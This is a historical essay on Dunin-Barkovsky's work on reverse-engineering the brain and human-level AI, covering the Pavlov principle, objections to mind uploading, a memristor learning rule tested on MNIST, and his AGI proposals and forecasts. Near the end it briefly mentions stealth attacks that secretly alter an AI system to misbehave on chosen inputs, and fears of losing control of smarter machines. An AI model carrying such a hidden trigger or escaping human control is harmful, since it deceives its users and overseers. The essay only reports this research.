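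An inborn ring represents nothing until it is connected to the senses. The team connected one to simulated receptors for head direction and let only these connections change with experience. Neighbouring directions came to activate neighbouring states, with some irregularities.

This is a workable design for one component of a brain. Experiments had shown that many connections in the cortex are inborn, but the four offered no evidence that real neurons use markers in this way. The 2012 timetable allowed one year to identify all such principles, of which the brain may have several hundred.

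### The Pavlov principle

In 2018 Dunin-Barkovsky and Solovyeva published a paper on reverse engineering that centred on what they called the Pavlov principle. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied conditioned reflexes, as when a dog learns to salivate at a sound that regularly comes before food. As Dunin-Barkovsky read him, Pavlov held that many of these reflexes, acting on one another, could explain human intelligence. In terms of neurons, the principle is that a network of cells, none of them intelligent on its own, can become intelligent through simple, gradual changes in the strength of its many connections.

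Dunin-Barkovsky's main evidence came from deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers, which had advanced rapidly since 2012. He took its success as proof that Pavlov had guessed correctly. That success does show that adjusting connections can produce abilities that nobody programmed, but it does not establish that the brain works in the same way. Engineers trained these networks by backpropagation, which passes the output error back through the layers to adjust each connection, and there was much evidence that real neurons could not do this. Dunin-Barkovsky pointed out that Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues had trained deep networks without backpropagation in 2014, and that brain systems such as the dopamine system seemed well suited to guiding changes in connections. He accepted that neither experiment nor theory had firmly established a common mechanism.

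The principle makes reverse-engineering the brain look like a smaller task, since a few learning rules might account for many of the circuits on the 2011 list. It also blurs the distinction between the two routes of 2012, because he was now using machines built by engineers as evidence about the brain. He later proposed reaching AGI by training an AI system under human guidance.

### Objections to moving a mind into a machine

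Russia 2045's promise of immortality required much more than Dunin-Barkovsky's project did. Researchers need to know the brain's general principles to build an AI from it, but to transfer a person they also need the details of that person's brain, including whatever holds their memories and character.

The philosopher Andrei Voronin, of the Institute of Philosophy, argued in *Время и вечность в проекте “Россия — 2045”* (Воронин, 2015) that even a technical success would miss its aim, because an avatar, a robot or a computer model would gain the promised immortality, not the person. In his view, people acquire their human qualities by growing up in a culture, largely through spontaneous processes that no institution controls, so nobody can locate these qualities, model them in a laboratory and transplant them. He added that neurophysiologists study thinking but not consciousness. The journal's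 editors attached a note saying that many Russian scientists disagreed, including the neurophysiologist Konstantin Anokhin, who had told the journal that consciousness and memory were the subject of neuroscience.

Supporters argued that a mind does not need a biological brain. David Dubrovsky, a co-chairman of the council that hosted the 2012 seminar, compared replacing brain tissue to replacing a tooth, since an artificial tooth does the same job in a different material. Тучина reports that he saw no theoretical limit to such replacements. Щукин added that physically different carriers can hold the same information, and concluded that nothing in principle prevents a mind from running on a machine.

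If this is right, a machine could have a mind. But the machine would not necessarily be the same person, and Voronin's objection was about the person. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, told the 2012 congress that digital copying would allow backups of people. Two backups could then run at the same time, and they could hardly both be the original person.

Others doubted that the plan was practical. The geneticist George Church, a speaker at the New York congress, complained that Itskov's plans left out too much to be a real road map. Dillow found the first stage fairly realistic, since brains had already been linked to machines, but thought the later ones nearly impossible. Itskov replied that the American Moon landing would also have seemed impossible in 1939, thirty years before it happened. Martine Rothblatt, the founder of a biotechnology company, compared the project to the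 first liver and kidney transplants. These comparisons are weak, because scientists in 1939 already knew the physics of a flight to the Moon, whereas nobody in 2013 knew how a brain produces a mind.

### Objections to reverse engineering itself

Another criticism applies whether or not the goal is immortality. In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2012) argued that the brain is not the kind of thing that people can take apart and rebuild. He was criticizing Blue Brain and the American project SyNAPSE, but his argument is also relevant to Dunin-Barkovsky's project.

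Reverse engineers divide an ability such as vision into simpler abilities, divide the brain into parts, and match the abilities to the parts. Then they rebuild the parts and join them. This works if each part does its job largely independently of the others. Many neuroscientists had assumed that the cortex was like this, a set of nearly identical columns that all perform the same basic computation. Schierwagen replied that the columns are not uniform and that nobody had found the basic computation. He also noted that a part of the brain often serves several functions and that a function may depend on many parts. Solovyeva and colleagues open with the same picture of many similar units, citing a review titled "The cortical column: a structure without a function". However, their ring of states does not depend on identical columns, since the same principle could operate in quite different tissue.

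He also pointed out that many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, so observers cannot infer the arrangement from behaviour alone. But neuroscientists have other evidence. The anatomical map that Marr started from, for example, already excluded a great many possible circuits.

Schierwagen's most sweeping claim draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In Rosen's sense, a complex system contains loops of mutual dependence that no algorithm fully captures, and dividing the system into parts destroys these loops. Schierwagen concluded that reverse engineering the brain "must necessarily fail". But he mostly assumed that the brain is complex in this sense, and his conclusion depends on that assumption. Many researchers answer that the brain only seems indivisible because the right mathematics is still missing, which is close to Gelfand's view. Schierwagen thought that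 better mathematics would not remove the problem. Dunin-Barkovsky thought that existing mathematics was enough.

Koene's approach avoids some of these difficulties. He told the 2012 congress that researchers knew more about how neurons work and signal than about the brain as a whole, so they could imitate the brain at that level. They would not have to decide which part performs which function, but they would have to measure enormous numbers of cells and connections. Koene and Tuchina suggested that a project to emulate an insect's nervous system might be possible by 2018. Such a copy might work without anyone understanding it, whereas Dunin-Barkovsky's plan depended on finding the principles first.

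## Brain-like learning and human-level AI at NIISI

In late 2015, as the deadline for his scheme of the brain approached, Dunin-Barkovsky was also working on a narrower engineering problem, how to make a network of memristors learn on the chip itself. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store the strength of a connection. Negrov, Karandashev and colleagues (2015) proposed a method and tested it in simulation in *An Approximate Backpropagation Learning Rule for Memristor Based Neural Networks*. Dunin-Barkovsky was one of the six authors, along with two memristor specialists, Yury Matveyev and Andrei Zenkevich, and a younger NIISI colleague, Vladimir Shakirov.

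### Backpropagation

In a layered network, each neuron multiplies the outputs xᵢ of the layer before it by the strengths wᵢⱼ of its connections, adds up the results, and passes the sum zⱼ through a simple function f:

yⱼ = f(zⱼ), where zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ

During training, a computer compares the network's final outputs with the correct answers tⱼ. The error signal of an output neuron is δⱼ = tⱼ − yⱼ, and each of its connections changes by

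Δwᵢⱼ = η xᵢδⱼ

where η is a small positive number. A connection changes only if its input was active and the output was wrong. The learning rule for the Purkinje cell has the same form, with the climbing fibre supplying the error.

Neurons in the middle layers have no correct answers to compare with. Backpropagation calculates their error signals from those of the next layer, whose neurons carry the index k:

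δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ

Here f′ is the slope of f. Suppose a middle neuron connects to two output neurons with strengths 2 and −1, the outputs are too low by 0.3 and 0.1, and the slope is 1. The neuron's error signal is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it should have been more active.

### Why memristors are hard to train

Engineers arrange memristors in a crossbar, a grid of wires with one memristor at each crossing. The current through a memristor is the voltage across it times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up. A crossbar therefore calculates all the sums zⱼ in one physical step, without fetching weights from a separate memory. It also conducts in both directions, so the error signals can return through the same memristors.

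The difficulty is in changing the weights. The rule requires the product of xᵢ and δⱼ, but a memristor with these signals at its two ends responds to the voltage difference between them. Some engineers avoided the problem by training the network on an ordinary computer and copying the weights to the chip, or by training only the output layer. Others tried random changes to the weights, which was very slow and took four memristors per connection. Daniel Soudry and colleagues' more direct solution worked only if the memristor responded in proportion to the size and length of each pulse, and most real memristors did not.

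Negrov and colleagues used this irregular behaviour. Metal-oxide memristors have a dead zone, a range of voltages too low to change their resistance. In the proposed scheme, the neurons at the two ends of a memristor send pulses of opposite polarity, each with half the working voltage. A single pulse has no effect, but when pulses from both ends coincide, the memristor receives the full voltage and its conductance changes by one small step.

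The number of pulses represents the size of the signal. If one neuron sends 30 pulses and the other sends 12 on the same schedule, 12 pairs coincide and the memristor takes 12 steps. The change is thus proportional to the smaller of the two signals instead of their product:

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ sign(xᵢδⱼ) · min(|xᵢ|, |δⱼ|)

Each learning cycle has a strengthening phase and a weakening phase, in which the polarities are reversed. The neuron with the error signal sends pulses only in the phase that matches the sign of its error. The two neurons need only a common clock, not information about each other's signals.

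For a single training example, this rule changes every weight in the same direction as backpropagation, but by a different amount. A small enough step should therefore reduce the error. The guarantee is weaker when the changes are summed over many examples, as in the team's tests, because some totals can then have the wrong sign.

### The test and its limits

The team tested the rule on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The simulated network had 784 inputs, 110 middle neurons and 10 outputs, one for each digit, so a physical version would need about 87,000 memristors. The network trained on 60,000 digits and then had to recognise the other 10,000. The team also varied the number of signal levels and the return path of the errors. These are the average error rates over ten runs, after 50 passes through the training digits:

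| Signal levels | Product, same connections | Smaller signal, same connections | Product, random connections | Smaller signal, random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 36.0% |

Ordinary backpropagation misread 1.8% of the digits and the new rule misread 2.4%, or about 180 and 240 digits. But the 2.4% figure assumes perfectly continuous signals, which pulses cannot provide. With up to 100 pulses per signal, the error rate was 2.7%, which is a fairer figure for the proposed hardware. With only 20 pulses, the rule misread more than one digit in nine.

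The random connections come from Lillicrap's 2014 method, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. The method did fairly well here with exact signals but poorly once the team added either approximation. The team judged it unsatisfactory for their purpose, although it would have been simple to build.

Negrov and colleagues acknowledged that they had demonstrated only a proof of concept in MATLAB and had not designed a circuit. They had not dealt with thermal noise or differences between individual memristors, and they lacked the data to simulate either properly. Turning signals into pulses was also laborious. They expected the rule to tolerate some faults, because each step only has to be roughly right. They promised more detailed studies and a physical version.

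The paper's title also became more modest. dblp lists the 2015 preprint as "A Plausible Memristor Implementation of Deep Learning Neural Networks", while the version published in *Neurocomputing* in 2017 has the present title, which adds "approximate" and drops "implementation". Krestinskaya (2019), in *Learning in Memristive Neural Network Architectures Using Analog Backpropagation Circuits*, still called the design of these circuits "an open problem". In 2026 training on memristor chips remains mostly a research subject, and developers train the largest AI systems on digital processors.

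### From local learning to general intelligence

Dunin-Barkovsky continued to connect hardware with the brain in a 2018 talk on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on neurons. His Pavlov principle, published the same year, has much in common with the memristor rule. *Современный передовой уровень искусственного интеллекта для умной медицины* (Колесниченко, Мартынов and colleagues, 2019), an article on AI in medicine, quotes a formal version of the principle, in which each connection changes gradually as a function of the error and activity signals available at that connection, and the network eventually works without error. The memristor rule changes connections in exactly this way, but the claim of eventual error-free operation is too strong, since the simulated network still made mistakes after 50 passes.

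The medical article, which Shakirov co-wrote, also describes Dunin-Barkovsky as scientific head of iPavlov, a project at MFTI, supported by Sberbank, to build software for conversation. According to ICT.Moscow's *iPavlov*, the project began in 2017 and produced an open-source library that might eventually replace some call-centre staff. Its aim was much more practical than human-level AI, but it required the use of language, which he and Shakirov soon put at the centre of their proposal.

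The two had already reviewed how close AI was to human abilities. *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence* (Shakirov, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski, 2018) used perplexity as one measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a language model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. In *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016), Shakirov had calculated a human figure from a lower bound of 0.648 bits of uncertainty per character, estimated by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, this gives 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or about 12 words. The best result Shakirov listed on a billion-word benchmark was 24.2. He expected that models with low enough perplexity would write coherent stories and reason consistently.

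In 2016, Shakirov thought superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. One of his arguments was that neural networks already matched the functions of about 70% of the human cortex, and that the remaining 30% should be no harder. This argument is weak because the area of a brain region is not a measure of how hard its functions are to reproduce. The forecast was Shakirov's own, and Dunin-Barkovsky did not sign it.

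### The proposal of 2019

In *A Way toward Human Level Artificial Intelligence*, Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov (2019) presented ideas from two years of work with few resources. They gave no date for success. They argued that forecasts could be far too pessimistic, since people in early 1957 were still predicting artificial satellites within 50 years and Sputnik flew that October.

Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov accepted a simple definition of AGI as an intelligence no weaker than any human's. A jury of experts could apply it by comparing systems, though it does not specify what to build. Other researchers, including Tomas Mikolov, had proposed approaching AI through a long series of small steps. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov objected that psychologists could list human abilities endlessly, and that many of these probably depended on a few basic skills that nobody had identified. They thought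 a system should instead learn to behave like a person.

They thought deep learning alone would not be enough, because all animals learn in much the same way. Drawing on Pavlov, who called language the "second signal system", they identified language as the missing element. Language lets many brains work on one task and store their knowledge in books, so that each child can start from what earlier generations learned. They concluded that a human-level AI must be fluent in a natural language.

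Their system, the "Adaptive Integrator of Artificial Intelligence Competences" (AI2C), was to be a computer with cameras, microphones and touch sensors, running ready-made AI programs from GitHub. A module called the "Adaptator" would learn to adjust the system's behaviour to match its human operators' corrections. The system would keep a lifelong record of its inputs and outputs, and people would teach it as they teach a child. Robots with the same sensory network could also learn from each other's records, which the two men called the beginning of a robotic cultural evolution.

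This is only an outline. The paper assigns all the difficult work to the Adaptator but gives no algorithm for it and doesn't explain how the separate programs would exchange information. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov described their contribution as "just the ideas" and mentioned a rough estimate of the resources required without giving a figure.

They defended the lack of detail by pointing to image recognition, where deep networks had learned to recognise objects without definitions because people supplied the correct answers. But those networks had more than a million labelled pictures, each with a definite answer. A teacher who corrected AI2C every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost a year to provide a million corrections, and "more like a person" is a much vaguer standard than "a picture of a cat". There is no record that anyone built the system or held the annual contest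 of intelligence they proposed for the NeurIPS conference.

### The collections in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*

Dunin-Barkovsky also edited a collection on the subject with Gorban and Lillicrap, "Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI", in the journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*. The editors invited plans for human-level systems, accounts of unsuccessful attempts, and even papers written by advanced AI.

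The four papers they published were far more modest. Dunin-Barkowski (2020) summarised them in his editorial, *Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI*. Karimpanal and Bouffanais made a learning program reuse its most informative past experiences. Tapia and colleagues had a robot apply learned movements in virtual fencing. Bac and Zinovyev reviewed ways to simplify data with many dimensions, and Tyukin and colleagues used one AI system to teach another to detect pedestrians. Each could be a useful part of a larger system, but none was an attempt to build one. Dunin-Barkowski acknowledged that specific research on human-level AI was scarce.

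The second volume was similar. It included two papers by Rivera and colleagues, one on a robotic arm that builds a library of movements from demonstrations and one on simulated tanks that learn to cooperate. Limbacher and Legenstein modelled how related inputs gather on the same branch of a neuron, which might protect memories from being overwritten. Krauss and Maier reviewed theories of consciousness.

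### From "imminent" to unclear

In his editorial of December 2020, Dunin-Barkovsky wrote that "the era of strong AI is imminent", strong AI being another name for AGI. He was less certain by the end, where he wrote only that there was a chance of achieving it soon. He named four directions of work:

- **General learning methods with ever more computing power.** He cited Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.
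- **New mathematical tools**, which Gorban and his colleagues were developing.
- **The search for a counterpart of backpropagation in the brain**, which Lillicrap was pursuing. Success might speed up learning in machines.
- **Continuous human teaching of a system assembled from existing AI programs**, his own proposal with Shakirov.

Each direction except the reliance on computing power belonged to one of the collection's three editors. Sutton's essay also argued against much of the rest, on the grounds that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that build in human ideas about how thinking works.

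In January 2023 Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban were much more cautious. They called existing AI systems "specialized gadgets" and wrote that it was unclear when, or even how, general AI could be achieved. They considered slow learning one of the main obstacles. People often learn from one or a few examples, while classical statistics suggests that reliable learning needs many.

Gorban's mathematics may explain this. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n. With 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01, so the directions are almost perpendicular. A simple boundary can then separate one new example from a great many old ones, and a system can learn the new example with little effect on the rest. This works only if the data really vary in many independent ways.

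The journal received their text on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They did not mention GPT-3, although Dunin-Barkovsky had cited its 2020 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", in his first editorial. They instead welcomed a return to the study of real brains, including the cerebellum and the glia, the cells that surround and support neurons. Dunin-Barkovsky had chosen this route in 2012.

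They also wrote that the safety of AI "should be prioritized without any doubts". For this they cited work by Tyukin and colleagues on stealth attacks, in which someone secretly alters an AI system so that it misbehaves only on chosen inputs. In 2016, Shakirov had instead worried that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

By late 2026, the strongest AI systems came from general learning methods and enormous computing power, continuing the line of work that included GPT-3 in 2020. Developers also refine these models with human feedback, which slightly resembles the teaching of AI2C, but the models first learn from vast amounts of data. Their progress makes "imminent" look like a better forecast than it did in 2023, though people still disagree about when AI will match humans at everything.
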